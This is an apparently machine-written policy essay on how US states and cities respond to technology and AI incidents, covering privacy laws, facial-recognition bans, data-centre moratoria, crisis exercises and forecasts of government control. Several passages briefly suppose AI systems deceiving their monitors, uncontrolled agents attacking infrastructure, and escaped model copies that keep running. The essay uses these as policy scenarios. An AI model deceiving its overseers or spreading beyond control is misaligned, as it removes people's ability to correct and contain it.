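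Companies can spread a state's rule beyond the states that adopt it. Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard for all their customers, as many companies did with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. In 2019 Microsoft said it would give every American the main rights in California's privacy act. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three frontier laws could become a national standard in practice.

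The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that this process works only when a market is too large to abandon and treating its customers differently is impractical or too expensive. The second condition did not hold for ChoicePoint. The company could easily sort its letters by address, so it warned only Californians until it came under pressure to warn others.

Frontier laws meet Bradford's second condition in some respects. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so it can't easily run one set of safety tests for Californians and another for Texans. Anyone in Texas can read the safety framework it publishes for California. If it discovered that a model had been deceiving its monitors in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, it would have to report this to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Once it had written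 the report, it would gain little by making California wait. Colorado's notices are more like ChoicePoint's letters, because an employer can explain an automated rejection to an applicant in Denver and say nothing to one in Dallas.

California is therefore likely to have much more influence over frontier AI than its share of the American population suggests. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Even so, state laws leave more independent rule-makers than a single federal law that preempted them would. Illinois could add audits without California's agreement, and New York could require a shorter deadline. If AI companies based in California put pressure on its officials, other states could keep their own laws unchanged.

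### Who can afford to comply

Privacy laws also burden small firms with the kind of fixed costs that could push small developers out of a state. An economic assessment prepared for California's attorney general in 2019 estimated that initial compliance with the state's privacy act would cost about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and about $2 million for one with more than 500. At those estimates, a firm of ten would pay $5,000 per employee and a firm of 10,000 would pay $200. A company has to pay some of these costs again when states' rules differ.

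The best evidence on concentration comes from Europe. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors for jobs such as showing advertisements and counting visitors, and many of these vendors collect personal data. A week after the law took effect, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU.

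They were less likely to drop the largest vendors, so concentration among vendors, measured by the sum of their squared market shares, rose by 17%. The increase came mostly from vendors that handle personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. The market shrank, but the large data companies that the law was meant to restrain gained a larger share of it.

Most of the effect disappeared by the end of 2018, as websites went back to using as many vendors as before, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. The GDPR is also one law for a whole continent, so the study doesn't measure the extra cost of complying with laws that differ. It shows that customers may drop small suppliers as soon as a new rule makes them nervous, and that the change may not last unless regulators keep up the pressure.

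State frontier laws should have less effect of this kind because their heaviest duties fall only on the developers that already dominate the market, those with more than $500 million in revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set higher thresholds, requiring continuous outside assessment only of companies that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

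Laws like Colorado's are more likely to favour large suppliers. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications needs technical documents from the developer, and it may trust Microsoft more than a six-person startup to provide them. But Colorado's new law also reduces one advantage of large suppliers. It divides blame between the developer and the business that uses the system, and bars contracts that shift liability contrary to that division, so a large developer can't win the bank's business by promising to pay for the bank's mistakes.

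## City and state bans on facial recognition and data centres

American cities have less power over AI than states do. A city council can decide what city agencies buy and how they use it, and it usually decides what people may build in the city. If a chatbot gave the city's fire department dangerous advice, the council could cancel the contract, forbid city employees to use the product, and refuse a permit for the developer's next data centre. It could not make the developer retrain the model or stop a resident from downloading another one.

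A local government has these powers only if its state has granted them, and the state can usually take them back. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause data-centre applications after hearing doubts about their legal authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

Cities have mainly used their power over their own agencies against facial recognition, and their power over land against data centres.

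### Facial recognition bans

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces and lists the closest matches. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first city to ban its own agencies from using it. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, soon did the same, according to the legislative tracking firm MultiState. Supporters of the bans objected to mass surveillance and cited research showing that some systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces.

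The best-known facial recognition mistake became public a year later, on 24 June 2020, when newspapers reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family that January and held him for about 30 hours. Software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a blurry picture of a shoplifter. A month before the reports, a police officer in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd, setting off protests across the country. Boston's council voted for a ban the same day the Williams story broke, so it had evidently prepared its ordinance beforehand. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans on police use by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021.

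Three large companies acted even faster than the cities. On 8 June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. The day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it, which has still not happened.

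The pauses probably had little effect on the police. The search that led to Williams's arrest used software from DataWorks Plus, with algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing, and none of those companies joined the pause. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos collected from the internet, also kept selling to police. The pauses reduced the number of possible suppliers and left the market to specialists with less reputation to lose.

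States mostly set conditions on police use of facial recognition rather than banning it. In 2021, the security trade magazine SDM named Vermont and Virginia as the only states with outright bans on police use. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts fifteen states that limited police use in some way by the end of 2024.

### What three bans cover

| Ban | Who has to obey it | What it leaves out |
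|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | City departments, which may not use the software or information obtained from it | Private businesses, federal agencies, and results a department receives by accident |
| Boston, 2020 | City officials, who may not use the software or ask others to run searches | Private businesses, federal agencies, and results that another agency produced without being asked |
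| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | City bureaus, and private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels | Federal agencies, people unlocking their own phones, and uses that another law requires |

Portland's ban is the broadest because it covers private businesses. It also lets people sue a business that violates it and recover their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater.

New York City may pass a similar ban. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that by August a majority of the council and the mayor's administration supported restricting businesses' use of facial recognition on customers. The campaign's main target is the arena's owner, who has used the technology to turn away lawyers involved in lawsuits against the venue. A ban there would affect far more shops than Portland's, but the software's makers could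 still sell it elsewhere.

### How the bans held up

Virginia's ban on local police use of facial recognition took effect in July 2021 and lasted a year. The law that replaced it allows many uses but requires software that scores at least 98% in federal accuracy tests. Police can't arrest someone based on a match alone. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes the new rules as mostly subjective guidelines that permit broad police use.

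New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. Murders rose sharply over the next two years, and Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* reports complaints that the ban was hindering police. In July 2022 the council allowed police to use facial recognition in investigations of violent crime. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that for two years officers had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned passers-by for wanted people. This went beyond the 2022 rule, which permitted searches for particular suspects but not continuous scanning of the streets.

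Other police forces got around bans by asking nearby agencies for help. A regional intelligence centre and police in nearby Daly City ran searches for San Francisco police, none of them successful. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 requests to the suburb of Leander, which has access to Clearview, and some led to arrests (Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*). Austin's rules also cover information obtained from the technology, though with exceptions.

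Bans on facial recognition don't always make clear whether police can use results from outside agencies. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought officers could, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Markup (*Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans*, 2021) that the ordinance had no such exception, because it barred the city from spending even staff time on facial recognition. The digital rights group EFF recommends that every ban expressly cover information derived from the technology, since otherwise employees can ask someone else to run the search.

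A city cannot ban federal agencies from using facial recognition. POGO's *How are states responding to facial recognition surveillance* reports that the FBI ran about 4,000 searches a month in the 2018 fiscal year, many of them on state driving licence photos. In early 2026 immigration agents scanned people's faces with a phone app in Minneapolis, where the city has barred its own police from using facial recognition since 2021. Congress could stop federal use, and *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that five Democrats reintroduced a bill to do so in September. The bill would also withhold some federal grants from states that did not pass a matching ban.

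Despite these reversals, most city bans seem to have survived. Biometric Update's figures add up to 23 bans by the end of 2021. New Orleans no longer counts, but Anchorage, Alaska, passed a near-total ban on government use in 2023 (Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*). This suggests a little over twenty bans in 2026, if no other city has repealed or added one. Campaigners still cite San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Minneapolis when arguing for a ban in New York (Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*).

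There is little good evidence about what the bans have achieved, because researchers have mostly studied cities that adopted the technology. In a 2022 paper, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues linked police use of facial recognition to larger racial disparities in arrests. In a 2024 study of 268 cities, they found that violent crime fell after police adopted it, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence. Neither paper compares cities before and after a ban. Wrongful arrests have continued in places without bans, and the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over them in 2026, in Maryland and Florida.

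### The spread of data-centre moratoria

Local opposition to data centres has grown much faster than the movement against facial recognition did. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that local governments adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026. By October nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had one, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) gave a much lower figure in late July, "at least 100". Trackers presumably differ in what they include, so the difference between the June and October counts may exaggerate the growth.

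In 2026, up to the day after the midterms, voters favoured tighter control in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

A typical moratorium stops a city from accepting data centre applications for a fixed period while officials write permanent rules. In Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI runs a very large data centre, the council rejected an 18-month pause on a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted one although nobody had applied to build a large data centre there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes this as a new phase, in which governments restrict data centres before developers propose any.

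People mostly object to data centres' noise, pollution, and use of electricity and water. Brookings adds that some fear AI will take jobs or give technology companies too much power. These complaints cross party lines, unlike opinion on many other subjects in American politics.

### Pauses in New York and Texas

State governments have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature voted to stop permits until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

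New York imposed the first statewide pause on 14 July 2026, by executive order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) sets out its terms:

- It covers data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, except those mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.
- The state's environmental department stops processing discretionary permits, such as those for air pollution or wetlands.
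- Permits from local governments are unaffected, so a large project that needs no discretionary state permit can continue.
- The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of data centres' environmental effects. The order sets no deadline for the study, though officials described the pause as lasting up to a year.

In June the legislature passed a stricter bill, which would impose a one-year moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more (Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026)) and add new electricity and water rates and labour protections (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill needed more work, and it was still awaiting her decision in September (Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

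The practical effect is hard to judge. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, notes that the state has not attracted the biggest sites. But nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre projects were waiting to connect to its grid in May, including more than 8 gigawatts that had joined the queue in 2025 (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026). Queues like this overstate what companies will build, because developers often apply in several places for one project.

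Texas attracts far more data centres, so a pause there could matter more. On 21 September Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to suspend all data-centre permits until the grid operator had audited the projects waiting to connect (Enerdata, *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns*, 2026). *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as the latest of several steps he took against data centres before the November election.

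The regulator kept permitting data centres, and two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour (2026), *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Some permits evidently went through an automatic filing system. In October the regulator shut that system down and suspended the permits it had issued since the order (Sundeen (2026), *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*). By 18 November, two weeks after the election, the regulator was reviewing applications again (Scripps News (2026), *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

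### How much construction the opposition stops

Estimates of the effect of opposition on data centre projects differ widely. According to coverage reposted on longform.social, Data Center Watch found that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch also counted 833 opposition groups in 49 states.

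The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects in places with moratoria and reached a very different conclusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Those places had about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, but the moratoria were likely to delay only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. The analysis left out the Texas pause. Most moratoria covered the wrong site or the wrong permit, or would end before they affected construction. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

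Both estimates could be roughly right. Data Center Watch counts projects that residents stopped by any means, including lawsuits and zoning votes, while SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria. A project that one county blocks also counts as a loss even if the company builds it in the next county. Both organisations have a commercial interest, since Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk and SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of construction. The SemiAnalysis figure is more useful for assessing the national supply of computing power, because it compares delays with everything being built.

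After allowing for cooling, 2.3 gigawatts could run more than a million H100s, or over half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The delays are small for the industry but could be serious for the companies that planned to use those three sites.

### What cities could do after an AI incident

Cities can act within days. Boise's mayor proposed a moratorium on 6 November and the council approved it on the 10th, with immediate effect. A mayor could probably suspend a city contract with an AI developer even faster.

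A ban on city use would take effect at once, but losing one city's business would barely affect a frontier developer. A moratorium on new data centres would limit computing capacity, which the developer badly needs, but only a year or two later, when the delayed data centres would have opened. Existing data centres would keep running, so a model that had just caused a disaster could continue to operate from one in the same city.

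A city would also need a land-use reason for a moratorium on data centres. Judges are used to moratoria that give officials time to study noise or water. They might be much less willing to accept one adopted because an AI model in another state had attacked a bank, since refusing a building permit would not prevent another attack.

State privacy law has affected developers more directly than city bans, none of which has changed a developer's business as much as an Illinois law changed Clearview's. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints. The ACLU sued Clearview under that law, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide, though it could still sell to police outside Illinois.

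The events of July 2026 are poor evidence of how cities respond to an AI incident, because New York's order came two days before Hugging Face first reported its breach, and the moratoria were already spreading. But if an incident did occur, hundreds of opposition groups would already have members, model ordinances and experience of winning votes. In Kingdon's terms, much of the policy stream is ready. People who had not cared about a data centre's water use might join the campaign against it if a model running there shut down a hospital.

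Blocking a data centre rarely disperses ownership of computing power. If Boise turns away a company such as Amazon, the company can build in another city and will still own the chips. xAI powered part of its Memphis operation with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where Memphis's council has no authority. A city that refuses a data centre does gain a say over where computing power goes, but its refusal doesn't create a new supplier.

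Moratoria on new data centres may help the largest companies. Suppose Amazon has ten possible sites and a small cloud company has one. A six-month delay at one site would inconvenience Amazon but could bankrupt its competitor. Fewer new data centres would also make existing ones more valuable, and the largest companies own most of those.

A size threshold reduces this problem. A 49-megawatt data centre, which New York's pause would not cover, could power roughly 30,000 H100s after allowing for cooling. That is plenty for a small cloud company that runs open-weight models for its customers, but far too few for a frontier developer. But Santa Fe County, New Mexico, cut its limit from 100 megawatts to 1 megawatt (Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*). The lower limit would exclude almost any commercial supplier.

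If enough American communities refused data centres, developers might build more of them in Canada or the Gulf states, and those governments would gain control over part of the supply of computing power. That would disperse control among countries, but the current delays are too small to cause it.

The federal government could also respond to widespread local refusals by hosting data centres on its own land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply. The Energy Department has already offered several sites. Some opponents want a national pause instead. A bill proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. Brookings finds little support for the bill in Congress so far. Although the movement began in county meetings, passing the bill after an incident would let Congress decide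 when construction could resume anywhere in the country.

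## Conditions under which the response to an incident fragments

Hundreds of local governments have paused data centres without waiting for Congress, whereas after September 11 Congress gave the federal government broad new powers within six weeks. The answers to six questions help to explain why responses differ so much, and a reporter could find most of those answers within a month of an AI incident.

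| Question | Where to look for the answer | Answer that favours dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Do people blame the government? | Polls on who was at fault; whether investigators question officials or only the company | Yes |
| Does the executive already have legal power over the model or its hardware? | A statute that officials can cite the same week | No |
| Is there a usable substitute beyond the government's reach? | Whether customers can move their work within weeks to a model that no federal order can stop | Yes |
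| Is Congress divided while states are active? | Votes and party control in Congress; bills already filed in the states | Yes |
| Does an organised group have a proposal ready? | A bill or model ordinance that predates the incident | Depends on the proposal |
| Is the danger continuing? | New victims, or officials who can't say that the system is contained | No |

### Why each condition matters

Officials have trouble asking for more power when voters blame them for a harm. If federal reviewers cleared a model that later killed people, a governor or a foreign prime minister could credibly offer to review models instead. But the federal government sometimes keeps its power even when its agencies are blamed. The Church Committee found that the intelligence agencies had abused their authority, and the committees and court that then supervised them were all federal.

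An executive branch can act within days if it already has a law that fits its purpose, as the Commerce Department did against two Anthropic models. But in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service, it was never clear how the law could apply, as jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The Pentagon ended up designating the company a supply chain risk. Engineers can also make a legal power less useful. The NSA could compel American companies to hand over foreigners' messages, but WhatsApp later encrypted its service so that it had no readable messages to hand over.

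Customers can leave a closed model only if another model can do the same work. CFG notes that open-weight models come without the deployment systems, safety tools and compliance frameworks that closed developers provide, so a hospital that switched would have to build or buy them. Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that Europe's lagging models may be no substitute in security work. Demand for substitutes should grow as governments gain power over closed models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that each increase in Washington's leverage makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive. Yet European cloud companies offered an alternative after the Snowden disclosures, and American companies' share of the European market still grew.

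When Congress is divided, there may be no bill that everyone able to block it would accept, as Tsebelis explains. State laws then stay in force, and states can pass more. But an emergency can overcome the division. In 2008, a Democratic Congress passed a Republican administration's bank rescue within two weeks, though with more oversight than the Treasury had proposed.

Groups with a finished proposal can act while everyone else is still working out what happened, as Kingdon would expect. The proposal may have little to do with the incident. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes how opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after mad cow disease spread to people and scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event had much to do with modified crops, but campaigners persuaded supermarkets to drop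 the crops, and some countries banned them.

Proposals that would centralise power, such as Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, may also never get a vote. In mid-September 2026, the Republican senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a shutdown bill, and Hawley and Sanders already had proposals. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported senators saying that none of these proposals was advancing. By the end of the month, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs, as News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported. Lieu has since won the post of House Democratic caucus chair. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members arrive.

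A continuing danger keeps emergency powers in use long enough for people to get used to them, which the ratchet effect requires. The danger also makes inaction risky for every legislator. But 25 states limited their officials' emergency health powers while Covid-19 was still killing people.

### How thirteen cases answer the questions

The four powers have rough equivalents in cases that did not involve AI: running the technology, supplying what it needs, controlling access to it or to the data it carries, and writing the rules. The answers below are judgements, and others might well disagree with a few of them.

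| Case | Government blamed? | Existing legal power? | Usable substitute? | Congress divided, states active? | Proposal ready? | Danger continuing? | Dispersed | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church Committee, 1975 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Rules, among federal bodies | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly (Soviet republics) | No | Partly | Running, rules | None |
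| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Rules | None |
| September 11, 2001 | No, at first | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | None | Access, rules |
| ChoicePoint, 2005 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Rules | Supply |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Rules | None |
| Snowden, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly (foreign states) | Yes | Yes | Access, rules | Supply |
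| WannaCry, 2017 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | None | None |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Rules | None |
| Police facial recognition, 2019–21 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (cities) | Yes | Yes | Rules | Supply |
| Emergency health powers, from 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rules, to legislatures | Rules, from towns to states |
| Anthropic shut-off, June 2026 | Partly (mostly abroad) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (abroad) | No | None clear | Access |
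| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None so far | None so far |

The power to write rules spread in nine of the thirteen cases, but control over supply spread in none and became more concentrated in three. There is reason to expect the same with AI, because a legislature can pass a law in weeks, whereas a new supplier of computing power needs chips, buildings, electricity and several years.

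Whether people blame the government matters less than the backlash view implies. Rules dispersed in all five cases in which people plainly blamed the government, and in four of the six in which they did not. After the ChoicePoint theft, for example, states copied California's notification law although hardly anyone blamed the government.

Of the four cases that involved a continuing danger, only September 11 clearly concentrated the power to write rules. In the other three, people feared something the government itself was doing, such as reading their messages, scanning their faces or closing their businesses. A continuing danger probably strengthens the executive only when most people think the executive is protecting them from it.

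Thirteen cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible combinations of answers, so most combinations don't appear among the cases. The sample is also biased, because people are more likely to remember scandals that led to a response. Some cases overlap, since California's legislature shaped the response to both ChoicePoint and Cambridge Analytica. Anyone who codes the cases also already knows how they ended. Only two cases involve frontier AI, and neither did much physical harm.

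These cases can still disprove claims that something always or never happens. ChoicePoint shows that rules can disperse without anyone blaming the government, and WannaCry shows that a government agency's flawed decision can contribute to worldwide damage without the agency losing its powers.

### Crisis exercises with officials

RAND, an American research organisation, has been rehearsing AI crises with officials and analysts. It had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios when Girven, a member of the team, described the series. He says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

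*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario that most closely resembles a continuing AI danger. In four sessions, participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

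The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They didn't think the government could do both. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards aggressive and disruptive measures, which supports the idea that a continuing danger favours central control.

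They also doubted that the government could carry out those measures. It didn't know which systems to disconnect, had little ability to shut them down selectively, and would need help from the companies that built and ran them. Much of the expertise was also in private AI labs. In a real emergency, the president might therefore gain legal authority while a few companies decided what was practical.

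*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which fifteen to twenty senior officials per country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded. That support made it difficult to act against the developer, because doing so meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's own account of its risks. Then an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT.

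Officials don't always want to restrict models, either. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. A central issue was whether to restrict the models or pursue the people misusing them.

These exercises are better evidence about the first week of a crisis than about the following year. Participants play national leaders and consider what the national government should do. The format therefore leaves out most of the ways control could disperse, such as a governor filing a lawsuit, a hospital changing supplier or a legislature repealing a law. In the robot scenario, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

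The exercises do suggest asking, before the other six questions, whether anyone knows what caused the harm. Until investigators can answer that, voters don't know whom to blame, and officials may choose a response aimed at the wrong culprit.

### When disasters led to treaties

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed American regulation but produced no treaty, because the damage stayed in the United States. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and within five months governments had negotiated two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed, had the necessary experts and included both the Soviet Union and the West.

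Having an international institution in place has not always been enough to produce a strong joint response. Fukushima received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. After Covid-19, governments spent more than three years negotiating a pandemic agreement that has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States. Rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder, as did their dispute over where the virus came from.

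Conditions strongly favoured the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists had found the ozone hole two years earlier, a UN body had already prepared the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable replacements to sell.

Like the six questions, these cases point to the value of a ready proposal, and like RAND's exercises, they point to the value of a clear cause. They also point to the need for an institution that rival governments trust. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so after an incident each government would be more likely to respond on its own.

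However, a treaty doesn't prevent fragmentation. The conventions that followed Chernobyl didn't cover whether countries should run reactors. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum, as AI Impacts recounts, whereas the Soviet Union only slowed construction. Governments might similarly agree to warn each other about escaped AI agents but make very different rules about which models people may use.

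### Forecasts of government control

Forecasters have mostly estimated how likely the US government is to take over AI development, not what it would do after an incident. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, from the research group IAPS, describes a workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They considered a future AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. They gave a 34% chance that, if an American developer builds the first such system by 2035, the government will lead the project and acquire the resulting system.

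The participants gave a 4% chance that the government will nationalise a company partway through the project. One thought a sudden disaster could lead to nationalisation, but another replied that officials would probably know about the labs' progress and so wouldn't be surprised. The group was far from certain about the 34% estimate, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%.

Other forecasts cover any kind of takeover. In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 20%. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of government control before 2030 at 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). The Kalshi price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April, for reasons that Octagon AI could not identify.

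None of these figures shows how much an incident would change the chance of a takeover. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a major AI incident before 2029 and a 20% overall chance of a takeover. That 20% is consistent with a 35% chance of a takeover if an incident happens and 15% if it doesn't, but also with 65% and 5%.

FutureSearch forecasts a 12% chance that another frontier developer will receive an order like the June directive by the end of 2026, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. It says these numbers could be too low if a deployed model caused a severe cyber or biological incident, but it doesn't estimate how much higher they should be or consider whether customers would then leave or states would pass laws.

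### Three invented incidents

Suppose an American company's closed model manages drug records at 300 hospitals. In the spring of 2027 it corrupts the records, patients die, and the company withdraws the model after two days. In one version, no government office had reviewed the model. In another, federal reviewers had tested and approved it. In a third, copies of the model have spread to other computers and are still attacking hospitals.

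| Power | No government review | Government approval | Copies still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model | Disperses slightly | Disperses somewhat, mostly abroad | Concentrates in law, though nobody controls the copies |
| Supplying computing power | Little change | Little change | Concentrates under federal direction |
| Granting or cutting off access | Concentrates among the remaining developers | Stays with the executive, under more supervision | Concentrates in the executive |
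| Writing rules | Disperses to states | Disperses to states and foreign governments | Concentrates at first |

Without a government review, most people would blame the company. The danger would be over, members of Congress would probably disagree about the remedy, and several states could extend existing laws. A few large hospital groups might move to open-weight models on their own servers. Most hospitals would lack the staff and money to do this, so they would choose another large closed developer, and the market would have one fewer serious competitor.

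This prediction would look wrong if leaders of both parties scheduled a vote within a month on a federal licence that displaced state laws. It would also look wrong if the Commerce Department used the incident to restrict other companies' models, or if most hospitals' new contracts went to small hosts of open-weight models.

If the government had approved the model involved in the incident, officials would share the blame and, like the ministers in the FlowGPT exercises, would hesitate to condemn a model they had supported. Their delay would give others time to act. States might require independent audits, and allied governments would have good reason to test American models themselves. Some foreign hospitals would switch to models they could keep. Congress would be more likely to appoint someone to supervise the reviewers than to abolish the reviews, much as it put the intelligence agencies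 under supervision in the 1970s.

The case for expecting dispersal would be much weaker if polls showed that people blamed only the company. A bipartisan bill to let the same reviewers block releases would also weaken it. It would also matter whether allies accepted the next American approval without running their own tests.

If copies of the AI were still running, the president would have the strongest case for emergency action, and legislators of both parties would be afraid to obstruct it. Federal officials would ask a few cloud companies to find and stop the copies, and might order data centres to disconnect. They would also want to stop anyone from publishing similar weights. Each government would gain emergency power at home, but none could manage the problem alone because copies could run abroad. The United States would need help from other governments, perhaps including China's.

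The companies would keep considerable practical influence. *The US government may find it difficult to seize control* argues that officials might be unable to take useful control of a lab once AI does most of its research. An administration that needed the lab's staff and models to fight the outbreak would have reason to bargain with the company instead of seizing it.

The concentration of control could fail within days if utilities and hospitals disconnected themselves without waiting for orders, or if governors issued conflicting shutdown orders and courts let them stand. If engineers found a reliable way to remove the copies within a week, the emergency might end before Congress passed anything. If instead the attacks continued for months and federal orders did little to stop them, people might blame the government, and states and foreign countries would have more reason to build their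 own defences.
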